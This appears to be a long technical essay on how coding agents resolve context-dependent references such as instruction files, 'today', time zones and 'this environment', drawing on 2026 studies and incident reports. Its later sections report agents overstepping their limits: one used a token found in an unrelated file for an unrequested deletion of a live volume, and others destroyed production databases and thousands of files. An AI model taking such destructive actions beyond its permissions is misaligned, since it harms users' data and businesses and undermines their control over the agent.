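Agre and Chapman built a program called Pengi on this principle. It plays Pengo, a video game in which a penguin kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them. A conventional program would give each bee its own symbol, such as BEE-34, which always refers to the same bee. Pengi instead keeps track of *the-bee-I-am-chasing*, which it picks out by its relation to the player and its role in what the player is doing. Different bees have that role at different times, so a rule about *the-bee-I-am-chasing* applies to all of them. Agre and Chapman call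 this deictic representation.

They also object that fixed symbols hide a lot of work. A plan with the step PUT-ON(A,B) is useless until whoever carries it out has determined which objects are A and B. They remark that this would be easy if every object had a bar code, but suitcases at an airport don't. Files and databases do have paths and identifiers, so pinning is more practical for a software agent than for a person or a robot, though the agent still has to match the identifier to its own situation.

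Deictic directions can be short when the writer can predict what the reader will see. Agre gave three people who didn't know the area a one-sentence route from his flat to a subway station, and all three found the station. The route included a turn "up the hill", which worked because only one hill was visible from that corner.

The same kind of wording can also lead a reader to the wrong place without warning. In *Writing and Representation* (1988), Agre describes following a friend's emailed directions, which told him to take the middle road of a three-way fork and stop at the first house on the left, near a white Honda. He could see only two roads, so he counted a large driveway as the third. The road he chose soon split in two, but by then he was looking for a house and didn't notice the split or the large sign for the road named in his directions. He came to the wrong house, but it was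 on the left and had a white Honda outside, and the car made him reluctant to reconsider his earlier steps.

The directions did contain two pins, the road name and the house number (27), but a pin only helps if the target displays it and the reader looks for it. He overlooked the sign and couldn't find any street numbers.

In an agent's instructions, a deictic phrase is the better choice when the writer wants the referent to change from run to run and can rely on the agent being in the right context. "The file you are editing" usually meets both conditions, but "the local database" often fails the second, and a mistake there has serious consequences. A writer can also combine a deictic phrase with a name, as in "run the migration on the database you are connected to, which must be shop_staging".

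### Instruction files that go out of date

Coding agents often read a project's instruction file months after somebody wrote it. Two studies from late 2026 tested what agents do when the file no longer matches the code. Neither discusses deixis, so the connection is an inference. An instruction such as "Use print() for progress messages" often rests on an unstated present-tense claim that the project uses print. That claim is about the day the instruction was written, so an agent that reads it as a claim about the day of the run has taken the wrong anchor.

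Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file gave one convention while the existing code consistently followed another. They then asked agents to add a feature that required four or five choices between the two. There were 16 kinds of choice, such as print or logging. For each kind, each option was the file's convention in some projects and the code's in others, so that a model's own preference couldn't decide the result. They tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. Each agent did every project twice with an extra sentence in the user's own instruction file and twice without it, for a total of 320 runs.

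Without the sentence, 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) matched the outdated file and 4.2% matched the code. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex CLI rewrote working code to fit the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

The extra sentence was an instruction to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" whenever documentation and code disagreed, and to report each inconsistency. With this instruction, 658 of 720 choices (91.4%) matched the code, neither agent rewrote existing code, and the tests passed in every run.

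Xu and Wu attribute the original behaviour to how the two sources reach the model. The harness delivers the instruction file as an instruction, whereas the code arrives as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank tool output lower to protect against hidden commands. The wording adds to the problem because a description phrased as a command still reads as a command after the code has changed. One sentence about precedence had a large effect even though the outdated file itself was the same in both conditions, which fits this explanation.

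Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, used real outdated lines from three public projects. Each line named a path that had been correct until the maintainers moved the code. In 732 runs, Claude Code, running Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5, fixed 22 small bugs with the line left as it was, corrected or removed. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent used the old path.

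| What the line gave | Line left outdated | Line removed | Line corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| a command for running tests | 78 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| a procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| the location of some code | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The difference between the cases seems to come from whether the task led the agent to the thing the line named. Every fix in the first project ended with running the tests, so the agents needed the test command. In the second, the line mattered most when the bug report was vague. The agents used the old folder in 39 of 40 runs when the report mentioned only the general area, and in 16 of 40 when it named the faulty function. In the third project, no task required the file the line named, and the agents had the right file within two calls. The study had only one project for each kind of line, so it can't separate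 the effect of the line from that of the project and its tasks.

The outdated test command also failed silently. The old test folder no longer existed, so the test program found nothing to run and exited with an error. But the agents had passed its output through a second command that shortens long output, and that command succeeded, so the harness recorded a success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated line, its first check of the fix ran no tests. Agents eventually fixed nearly every bug under all three versions, so a count of completed tasks would have missed the problem.

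The line about the tests was already pinned, since it gave a definite path, but pinning couldn't keep the tests at that path. Removing the line didn't fully solve the problem either, because in 20 runs on the second project the agents guessed the old folder from the structure of the code. The agents didn't correct an instruction file in any of the 732 runs, so the same obstacle remained for the next session. They hadn't been asked to, but Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest that an agent could at least propose the one-line correction in its final report.

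Xu and Wu's sentence works for conventions partly because it is itself deictic. "The existing code" refers to whatever code the agent finds when it runs, so one sentence served all 40 projects and nobody had to find the outdated lines first. The sentence would give the wrong result for a team that has just written down a new convention and hasn't yet changed the old code, a situation their study didn't include. A date beside each convention would help an agent compare it with the code's history and tell which is newer, but neither study tried dated lines.

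## Working out "now", "today" and "the latest"

A date beside a line in an instruction file helps an agent only if it knows the current date. A model has no clock of its own, so it has to work out "now" from habits learned in training, a date in the prompt, message timestamps, or a tool that reads a clock.

### Where the date comes from

If nothing supplies a date, the model tends to infer one from its training data. In *Dealing with the model date vs current date*, a post on the Cursor code editor's forum, a user reports that the agent assumed the date was 9 July 2024 and rewrote their code to treat anything later as a future date, even though the computer's clock was already past that day.

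"The latest" has a similar problem. Anthropic's *System Prompts*, which publishes the standing instructions for the Claude apps, lists the end of January 2026 as Claude Opus 4.7's reliable knowledge cutoff. If someone asks that model in December 2026 for the latest version of a software library, the newest version it remembers may be almost a year old. Knowing the current date won't give the model the newer version, but the model can infer from it that it needs to look the version up.

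Those instructions also contain a slot for the current date and time. In spring 2026 Anthropic said its apps gave Claude the date at the start of every conversation, but this didn't apply to the API, which developers use to build their own agents. By November Anthropic had reworded the description, which no longer mentioned the date.

OpenAI has supplied the current date to models used through its API, even when users didn't include it. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, sent GPT-5 only the words "current date" and got the right answer. He got it again, in French, after adding his own instruction to speak French, so the date came from text he hadn't written. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* tells developers to leave the date out of their prompts because the model already knows it in UTC, unless the application needs another reference point, such as the user's local date. *Using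 GPT-6.2*, OpenAI's guide to its newer models, doesn't repeat this advice, so developers who relied on it should check that the model still receives the date.

Other products leave it to whoever sets them up to supply the date. Open WebUI, a chat interface for language models, gives the model the date only if a prompt contains a placeholder for it, according to its *Temporal awareness*. Agno, an agent framework, has a setting that adds the date, and the example in its *Providing Datetime* uses UTC. A 2026 reply in another Cursor thread, *Agent doesn't know what day it is*, confirms that the editor wasn't passing the date to its agent at the time. It recommends another user's workaround, a standing rule that the agent run a date command before answering anything about time.

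### The wrong day in Los Angeles

Suppose a shop owner in Los Angeles types "summarise today's orders" at 17:30 on Saturday 5 December 2026. Los Angeles is eight hours behind UTC in winter, so on the agent's server, which runs on UTC, it is already 01:30 on Sunday 6 December. To keep the arithmetic simple, the shop takes ten orders an hour, day and night. The agent could search for any of these:

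| Date and day used | Range in UTC | Range in Los Angeles | Orders found at 17:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| server's date, UTC day | 6 Dec 00:00 to 7 Dec 00:00 | 5 Dec 16:00 to 6 Dec 16:00 | 15 |
| owner's date, UTC day | 5 Dec 00:00 to 6 Dec 00:00 | 4 Dec 16:00 to 5 Dec 16:00 | 240 |
| owner's date, Los Angeles day | 5 Dec 08:00 to 6 Dec 08:00 | 5 Dec 00:00 to 6 Dec 00:00 | 175 |

The owner wants the 175 orders in the last row. An agent that takes its date from the server finds only the 15 orders from the last 90 minutes. This raises no error, and the total is plausible for a slow Saturday, so the mistake could go unnoticed.

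In the second row, the agent has the right date but the wrong boundaries, so its result includes 80 orders from Friday and omits the 15 most recent orders. This mistake is easy to make when software turns a date into a database query. CNOE's *Date handling guide* (2025), written for a set of platform-engineering agents, gives an example that converts a request for one day into a range from 00:00:00 to 23:59:59 UTC, which is right for a user whose day follows UTC.

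If local time is UTC plus an offset *o*, the local day *D* covers this range in UTC:

from (*D*, 00:00) − *o* up to, but not including, (*D* + 1, 00:00) − *o*

In Los Angeles, the UTC offset *o* is −8 hours in December, so the day starts at 08:00 UTC. The offset changes to −7 hours in summer, so software should store the zone's name, America/Los_Angeles, instead of the number. On the two days a year when the clocks change, the midnights that start and end the day have different offsets, and the day lasts 23 or 25 hours.

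A developer who tried the agent in the morning could easily miss the first mistake, because in winter Los Angeles and UTC share a date from midnight until 16:00 Los Angeles time. The boundary mistake is already visible at 10:00, when the owner's day has 100 orders and the UTC day has 180.

UTC is a common default. Another agent product, described in AudioCodes' *Time and date variables*, gives the time in UTC unless the developer sets a zone. Open WebUI's time placeholder gives the browser's local time when a person types in the chat window, but the server's time when a request comes through the API or an automation. The owner could therefore see the right day when she tests her prompt in the chat window, then get a different day when the same prompt runs on a schedule.

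### When the run passes midnight

Suppose the agent checks every order with the warehouse and finishes at 00:30 on Sunday, Los Angeles time. It then searches the database again to write its summary. The anchor for "today" is the start of the run, so "today" should still mean Saturday. If the agent reads the clock again and correctly converts it to Los Angeles time, it gets Sunday and finds five orders.

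So reading the clock again can make the answer worse. The agent should work out when "today" starts and ends once, when it receives the message, and read the clock again only for instructions such as "don't phone a customer if it's after 20:00 now". Even with the right date, the agent may not know which total the owner wants. Saturday had 175 orders when she wrote and 240 by midnight, so the summary should state the hours it covers.

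A chat that stays open overnight causes the opposite error. In June 2026 a Cursor user who kept each day's work in a dated folder asked for "today's batch", and the agent processed the previous day's folder. The report, *Agent interprets「今日」from chat summary instead of current session date* (2026), gives two possible causes. The agent's prompt still gave the date as 22 June when it was the 23rd, and a summary of earlier work pointed to the folder for the 22nd. Because both pointed to the same day, it's unclear from this case which one misled the agent.

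According to the forum reply, Cursor sets the date when a chat begins and doesn't update it, so users could start a new chat each day or name the folder. An agent must therefore treat the start of the run as the moment when the user sent the message containing "today", which may be days after the chat opened. Some users regularly leave long gaps between messages. Willison (2026) had 11 Claude Code sessions open after closing dozens more, often left them for a day or longer, and estimated that he spent more time in these old sessions than in new ones.

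A harness can also set the date once, before any user arrives. According to *Date Handling in AI Platform Engineering Agents*, CNOE's software generates the date when it sets up the agent. If that agent runs for a week without a restart, it could start conversations with an old date.

### Deciding when an observation is too old

Elapsed time matters even when the user doesn't mention a day. If an agent looked up a share price ten minutes ago and the user asks about it again, the most recent price in the conversation is no longer the latest price, but if the user asks again about the radius of the Earth, a second search is unnecessary. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) introduces TicToc, a dataset for testing whether agents can tell these cases apart.

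They wrote 76 scenarios, of which 29 involved slowly changing information such as regulations, 25 moderately changing information such as hotel bookings, and 22 fast-changing information such as share prices. The agent could look things up in every conversation, and in some it could also act, for example by making a booking, and the user might later ask whether the booking still stood. GPT-4o generated conversations from handwritten examples, and 1,864 remained after filtering by GPT-4.1 and by hand. Each ended with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again.

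Every conversation had three versions, which differed only in the time before that last question. The gaps depended on how quickly the information changed:

| Information changes | Short gap, on average | Medium gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| slowly | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| moderately | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| quickly | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

At least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool or answer directly in each of the 5,592 versions. Cheng and colleagues dropped the versions on which the judges were unsure or divided and kept 3,016. They then tested 18 models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3 models. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are several generations older than the leading models of late 2026.

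Their main measure is the normalized alignment rate (NAR), the average of two success rates:

NAR = ½ × (TP ⁄ (TP + FN) + TN ⁄ (TN + FP))

The first fraction is how often the agent called a tool when people wanted it to. The second is how often it answered directly when people wanted that. An agent that always calls a tool scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so its NAR is 50%, the same as random guessing. An agent that calls a tool in 80% of cases where people wanted a call, and in 70% where they didn't, has a NAR of only 55%.

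Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%, which is unsurprising because the three versions of each conversation were identical. With a timestamp on every message, no model reached 65%. Most models called tools more often, whether or not people thought a call was necessary. Stating the elapsed time, as in "2 minutes passed", raised a few models' scores by at most a few points. The models also called tools more in longer conversations, even when the time gaps were similar, which suggests that they partly estimated elapsed time from the number of messages.

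The Qwen3 models' written reasoning helps explain the low scores. Timestamps appeared in fewer than 4% of the reasoning traces, and general words for time in at most about 16%. Some of the smaller models also called a tool after reasoning that they should answer directly.

A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped o3 and o4-mini considerably but made little difference to most other models. The largest gains came from training five small open models on people's preferences, by raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The models improved greatly on 26 scenarios they hadn't seen in training, so they had learned more than the right answers to particular cases.

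The score measures agreement with people, not whether the information had changed. The judges also saw all three gaps for a conversation together, which drew their attention to time, whereas a model saw one version. But people clearly agreed on the retained cases, so a score below 65% still shows that these models used the timestamps poorly.

### Newer models notice the date but may not use it

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models, most of them newer than those in TicToc, on a related problem in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* In one case, a user books a health check for 6 May, and the agent keeps notes about fasting and resting beforehand. On 5 June the user returns to the conversation and asks what to do tonight. The appointment has passed, but the agent has no record of whether the user went. The question and the notes are the same whatever the date, so only the date can justify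 different advice.

Four of the models showed their reasoning. When the prompt had no date, they called a clock tool in 157 of 168 responses. In tests set after the appointment, 342 of their 346 reasoning traces mentioned that the date had passed. This is clearly different from the results for the Qwen3 models in TicToc, although the task was also different. Yet 116 of the 346 responses both mentioned that the date had passed and told the user to prepare for the appointment.

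The models differed widely. When the appointment date had passed and the model had checked the clock, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still treated the appointment as upcoming in 20 of 24 responses, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B in 19 of 23, and the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in none of 21. The fifth model, qwen3-vl-plus, checked the clock once in 42 responses without a date. Su and colleagues used invented conversations in Chinese and automated judges, and didn't test the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

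They also compared ways of supplying the time. Each row shows the same cases, first with only a clock tool and then with the extra information.

| What the harness supplied | Still upcoming, clock tool only | Still upcoming, with the information |
|---|---|---|
| the current date in the user's message | 71 of 118 | 28 of 118 |
| the result of a clock call, already made | 73 of 124 | 32 of 124 |
| both dates, and whether the appointment had passed | 73 of 123 | 0 of 123 |

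The last row seems to conflict with TicToc, where stating the elapsed time barely helped, but agents in TicToc still had to judge whether two minutes, for example, was long for a share price or a baggage policy. In the health-check case, the harness had already made the only comparison needed. Even then, about half of the answers contained words associated with a completed event, which suggests that some agents assumed the user had gone. The word search also picked up cautious phrasing, so the share of answers that made this assumption may be lower.

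One explanation from Su and colleagues is explicitly about deixis. The old notes included a plan to rest "tonight" and continue "tomorrow", and the researchers suggest that models applied those words to the evening of the new question instead of the day the notes were written. The results fit this explanation, but the study didn't test it separately, for example by replacing "tonight" with a date. The researchers also suggest that models use the stored checklist because they are under pressure to give a concrete plan.

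### A clock outside the prompt

Everything so far puts the time into text, where a long conversation can bury it or a user can contradict it. Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, tried sending elapsed time directly into a model's internal calculations. The prompt might describe a saved result that stays valid for *T* seconds, while a separate channel supplies τ, the number of seconds since the system saved it. The model has to choose the right action from four options:

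if τ < *T*, reuse the result; if τ ≥ *T*, refresh it

Other problems involved background jobs, deadlines, usage quotas and idle sessions. The system turns τ into 31 numbers, using waves of different lengths and a logarithm, and adjusts the model's internal values *h* at 35 points:

*h*′ = *h* + α(γ*h* + β)

Small trained components calculate γ and β from τ, and α controls the strength of the adjustment. The underlying model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, kept its original weights, and the trained parts came to about 0.3% of its parameters.

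When τ, the hidden number that gave the model the time, was correct, the model chose the right action in 93.1% of cases. Accuracy fell to 55.1% when τ was always zero and to 33.2% when each problem got another problem's τ. In that last test, when the wrong τ called for a different available action, the model chose that action about 90% of the time. The model was therefore using τ, but it would also act on τ when a faulty clock made it wrong. When the prompt gave a false time and τ gave the true one, the model followed τ in about 91% of cases.

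An outside clock supplies τ, and Siavoshian and colleagues don't claim that the model keeps track of time itself. The hidden channel also doesn't beat ordinary text, since a version of the model that they trained with the elapsed time written in the prompt was right in 98.9% of cases. The hidden-channel model was right on only 50.7% of problems about a quota alone, which had appeared in training only in combination with other conditions. A few lines of code would solve every problem in the test, and the paper recommends code for simple expiry checks. The channel's possible advantage is that users can't alter it by typing, which matters only if the clock is trustworthy.

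### Choosing how to supply the time

A date in the prompt suits a short conversation that starts and ends on the same day. The agent needs no tool to find the date, and CNOE adds that the date gives all its agents the same reference point. The builder should also include the user's time zone.

Keeping that date current can be expensive. Model providers save the processed beginning of a prompt to avoid reprocessing it on each turn. Anthropic explains that the saved text has to match exactly, so changing a date near the top means reprocessing everything after it. Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* suggests sending the new information with the next user message or tool result instead. Since GPT-6.2, OpenAI has placed a request's top-level instructions after the conversation, so a builder could update the date there without changing the earlier text.

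A timestamp on every message is better for conversations with long gaps. It records when the user wrote "tonight", much as a publication date anchors "today" in a news article, an example from *It's High Time* (Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025). A long unattended run has no new user messages, so the harness also needs to timestamp tool results. Giving the agent the elapsed or remaining time may help too. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), telling agents at each turn how long they had left to negotiate changed the outcomes. But TicToc shows that an agent can ignore its timestamps. *AgentTime* (2026), which studies whether agents can manage their own running time, also concludes from TicToc that access to the time isn't enough.

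Calling the clock before each time-dependent action suits long runs because the reading is fresh when the agent needs it, but it adds a step that the agent has to remember. In the study by Su and colleagues, the four models that showed their reasoning called the clock in 93% of responses when the prompt had no date, but in only 18% when it had one. The supplied date was correct, so skipping the call was reasonable. An outdated one might discourage the call just as much, though the study didn't test this. When the time is critical to an action, the harness can make the call itself.

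OpenClaw, an agent harness that connects to chat apps such as WhatsApp, combines all three. According to OpenClaw's *Date and time*, the only time information in the system prompt is the user's time zone, so the saved text doesn't change. Each incoming message has a timestamp and can show the time since the previous one, and a status tool gives the current time. By default, the timestamps use the host computer's zone. If the host were set to UTC, the shop owner's message would have a Sunday timestamp, and the agent would have to convert it using the zone in the prompt. A builder can avoid this conversion by setting the timestamps to the user's zone.

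The harness can also do the date arithmetic. When the shop owner's message arrives, it could add that her local date is Saturday 5 December and that this day runs from 08:00 UTC on 5 December to 08:00 UTC on 6 December. At 00:30 her time, it could add that the day ended half an hour ago. The agent then only has to decide which day she meant.

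## Working out "this file", "here" and "this environment"

The harness can do the shop owner's date arithmetic because every local time corresponds to one time in UTC. Locations on computers have no such common scale, and even a full path doesn't show which server a command will change. That depends on a handful of settings, which often appear in neither the instruction nor the command.

### The settings that fix a place

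| Setting | Phrases that depend on it | How it can change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| working directory | "here", "./logs" | an earlier step moved to another folder and didn't move back |
| open or selected file | "this file", "this function" | the user clicks another tab |
| checked-out branch (the version of the code in the folder) | "the current code" | a second agent switches branches in the same folder |
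| cloud account and region | "our servers", "this environment" | a saved login supplies a different default |
| connection string (a database's address and login) | "the database" | a settings file overrides it |
| state file of an infrastructure tool | "everything we created" | somebody copies another file over it |

Kaplan's context has a single coordinate, *p*, for the place. For an agent, *p* has to be a bundle:

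*p* = ⟨directory, file, branch, account, region, connection, state⟩

Each tool reads only some of the settings that make up an environment. A command that lists files ignores the connection string, and a database program ignores the branch. An agent can therefore be working in the staging copy of the code while its database connection goes to the live system. If the user then types "reset this environment", the phrase doesn't refer to any single environment.

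Here is a short sequence in which one command reaches two databases. The names are invented.

```
export DATABASE_URL=postgres://db-stage-1/shop_staging
psql "$DATABASE_URL" -c "DELETE FROM carts"
source .env
psql "$DATABASE_URL" -c "DELETE FROM carts"
```

The program psql sends a command to a database. The second line empties the table of shopping carts in staging. The third loads the project's settings file, .env, perhaps because the agent needs a password from it for another step. In this project, the file also sets DATABASE_URL to the live database, so the last line, though identical to the second, empties the customers' carts. psql might print "DELETE 12" the first time and "DELETE 3480" the second, and that number would be the only visible sign that the target had changed.

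In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) reports a similar mistake on a real project, where a request for one new field ended with 87 tables deleted because the .env file pointed to production.

A wrong setting can also make things appear to be missing. An agent that lists a company's databases in the wrong cloud region may get an empty list, just as it would if the company had no databases.

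Sometimes the agent itself changes the environment. In July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explained a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. He said, in a statement Willison quotes, that the model had usually tried to redefine $HOME, the variable that holds the path of the user's own folder, to point to a temporary folder, and had then deleted $HOME by mistake. Most of these cases happened with full access and no sandbox, a barrier that limits which files a program can reach. The mistake may have happened because a variable set for one command often doesn't carry over to the next. "$HOME" would then mean the temporary folder in the step that created it and the user's real folder in the step that cleaned up.

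The best-documented failures of 2026 involve settings like these, but their accounts don't discuss deixis, and the failures didn't depend on a user's "here" or "this". The link to deixis is an inference, much stronger for some incidents than for others.

### February 2026: a state file from the old laptop

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. He was using Claude Code to set up a second website on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, with Terraform. Terraform builds servers, networks and databases from a written description and records what it has built in a state file, stored by default in the working directory. Its "plan" command lists the changes needed to match the description, "apply" makes them, and "destroy" deletes everything listed in the state file.

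Grigorev tells the story in his alexeyondata newsletter post, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, and in a Rootly interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?* He added the new site to the Terraform project that already ran the live course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude advised a separate project. He was on a new laptop, and the state file was still on the old one. Without that file, Terraform had no record of the platform, so it planned to create about a hundred resources when he expected five or six. The agent was running without permission prompts and had already created some of the resources when he stopped it.

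Grigorev told the agent to delete only the new duplicates, not to touch production, and to show him the list first. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from the old laptop and pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive into the folder it was using, which replaced the state file. It then proposed "terraform destroy". The agent wrote that since Terraform had created the resources, "destroying them through Terraform would be cleaner and simpler", and Grigorev let it go ahead. (He remembers the agent's wording differently in the interview.)

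His account implies that the same command would have done three different things that evening:

| Stage | What the state file listed | What "terraform destroy" would delete |
|---|---|---|
| before the first run on the new laptop | nothing | nothing |
| after the interrupted "apply" | the duplicates | the duplicates |
| after the agent unpacked the archive | the live platform | the live platform |

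The command deleted the platform's network, servers and database. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and scores, and AWS deleted its automatic backups along with it. AWS support found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account and restored it 24 hours later, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

Of the four incidents, this one most resembles a misread indexical. "Terraform destroy" works like "delete everything here", where the state file determines what "here" covers. Grigorev was still thinking of the duplicates, and the agent's message suggests that it was treating them as the target too. That message is better evidence than a later explanation, because the agent wrote it before anyone knew that something was wrong. The agent had itself changed the setting a few steps earlier, so its session record contained the information it needed.

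Restoring the state file caused the loss. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop, but the file's absence led only to duplicates. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424*, an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, calls the restored file outdated. It was older than the one it replaced, but it listed a platform that still existed, so the command could delete the platform.

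Other decisions made the damage much worse. One state file covered development, production and the new site, nothing protected the database from deletion, and the backups depended on the database. Grigorev had also approved the command, and he blames himself rather than Claude.

Afterwards he moved the state file to shared storage so that a new computer can't start with an empty one. This prevents the duplicates, but "destroy" would still delete everything in the shared file. Putting the new site in a separate Terraform project does more to limit the damage, because "destroy" would then cover fewer resources. He also turned on deletion protection in Terraform and AWS, set up backups that don't depend on the database, and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. He kept both sites in the same AWS account because a second account would be too much work for one person.

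### April 2026: a deletion nobody asked for

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. On 24 April, an agent in the Cursor editor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted its live database. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it came across login details that didn't match. It searched for an API token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. It then used the token to delete a storage volume, roughly a virtual disk, at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds and included the backups on the same volume.

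The request contained no deictic expression. It identified the volume by an ID beginning "3d2c42fb", which would refer to the same volume from any folder or environment. But the ID doesn't show whether the volume is in staging or production, and the request didn't name an environment for Railway to check it against.

Crane then asked the agent why it had done this. It answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. If that is right, the agent mistook the context by assuming that, because its task was in staging, the volume mattered only there. Crane calls the answer a confession, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* calls it illuminating.

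The agent's explanation is weak evidence of what happened inside the model. The model wrote it afterwards, when asked to explain a mistake, and somebody who had read the session's log could have written much the same list. The log can be used to check some of the list, such as whether the agent looked up the volume before deleting it, but not whether the agent guessed, because a guess isn't logged. The agent may have thought that the volume belonged to staging, or that deleting it there would leave production alone, or it may not have considered what the deletion would affect at all.

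The other causes don't depend on the agent's explanation. Nobody had asked for a deletion, and Crane's rules prohibited the agent from taking destructive actions without a request, so it had no permission to delete even a volume that held only staging data. The token was also far too powerful. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete live data.

Crane writes that every Railway token has full access. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, including ones limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. They agree that this token could reach everything in the account.

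At first, the newest backup PocketOS could use was three months old. Rental companies had customers arriving on Saturday morning and no record of their bookings, so Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reproduces a message dated 27 April announcing the recovery, and notes that the publication had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

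Railway changed how its API deletes volumes. Customers who deleted a volume from the web dashboard already had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. A Railway employee explained this difference in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, to another customer who had lost a volume on 13 April. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, extends the 48-hour delay to the API. The company also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make each token's scope clearer. The delay won't help an agent choose the right volume, but it gives the owner two days to notice a wrong choice.

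### July 2026: the live database in a disposable slot

In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 access to the live database of a personal project. The agent was using a tool called Prisma to repair the database's schema (the design of its tables). On 28 July, the agent ran the command "prisma migrate diff", and Prisma deleted all 22 tables. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

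This version of Prisma needs a second database, called the shadow database, where it replays a project's past migrations to compare them with the current schema. Madden, who writes for Prisma, explains that Prisma erases the shadow database at the start of every run without a confirmation prompt. Prisma can often create this database itself, but many hosting companies don't allow that, so the user has to supply a connection string. The agent supplied the string for the live database.

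The reference was exact here too, since the connection string identified one particular database and Prisma connected to it. The agent's mistake was to give that database the wrong role. "Shadow database" is a role, somewhat like *the-bee-I-am-chasing* in Pengi. It means, in effect, *the-database-I-may-erase*, and whoever fills in the setting decides which database has that role.

The agent may have chosen the live database thinking it was a disposable copy, which would be an error of context. Or it may have known the database was live but thought Prisma would only read it, which would be an error about the tool. The published description fits both explanations. The command's name makes the second mistake easy, since "diff" usually means a comparison that changes nothing.

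People can make the same mistake. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake* (azarapersi), a Railway user describes passing a live business's connection string to the same setting and losing every table. The post doesn't mention an agent. In an automated reply, Railway said it couldn't restore the data. Since this mistake can erase a database with or without an agent, the hazardous tool explains much of the July loss, and the developer's decision to give the agent access to production explains much of the rest.

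Prisma already had some protection against agents. The company announced in *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* that its software would detect common AI agents and require explicit permission before they could run "migrate reset", which erases a database. Eleven days before the incident, Prisma (2026) extended the check to "db push --accept-data-loss". Both commands have names that hint at the danger, unlike "migrate diff".

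Madden's article appeared two days after the incident and presents Prisma 8 as a structural solution. The new version has no reset command and no shadow database. It plans a migration by comparing two versions of the schema without connecting to any database, so there is no setting that could contain the wrong connection string.

Each database also records its schema version, and a migration will not run unless that is the version it was written for. Madden says this stops a migration sent to the wrong database, but it works only if the two databases have different versions. A migration meant for a staging database would still run on a live one at the same version. He also acknowledges that no tool can stop an agent that has the live connection string from connecting directly.

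### September 2026: folders that led somewhere else

A developer asked Claude Code to refresh a project's mirror, a second copy used for testing. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. The agent's script followed them into the working project and deleted the files there. Antipov (2026) gives the fullest account of the incident in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*.

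Suppose, with invented names, that D:\mirror\prices is a junction to D:\project\prices. The full path D:\mirror\prices\2019.csv begins with the mirror's name but refers to a file in the working project. Checking the working directory, or checking that every path began with D:\mirror, wouldn't have revealed this, because the junctions were inside the folder that the agent had correctly identified as the mirror.

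The script deleted 55,550 files, according to its log, and took 103 seconds. The developer counted 7,332 of them as part of the old mirror and the other 48,218 as live. The script also damaged the project's local version history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on another machine.

SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* says that the AI failed to recognise the junctions as links. The deletions show only that the script mishandled the junctions. The model may still have known what a junction was, since programmers who understand links also write scripts that follow them by accident.

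So the agent correctly identified the folder that "here" referred to. The developer had asked it to refresh the mirror, and deleting the old copy was a reasonable way to do that. The harm came from a faulty script with write access to the only current copy of the project.

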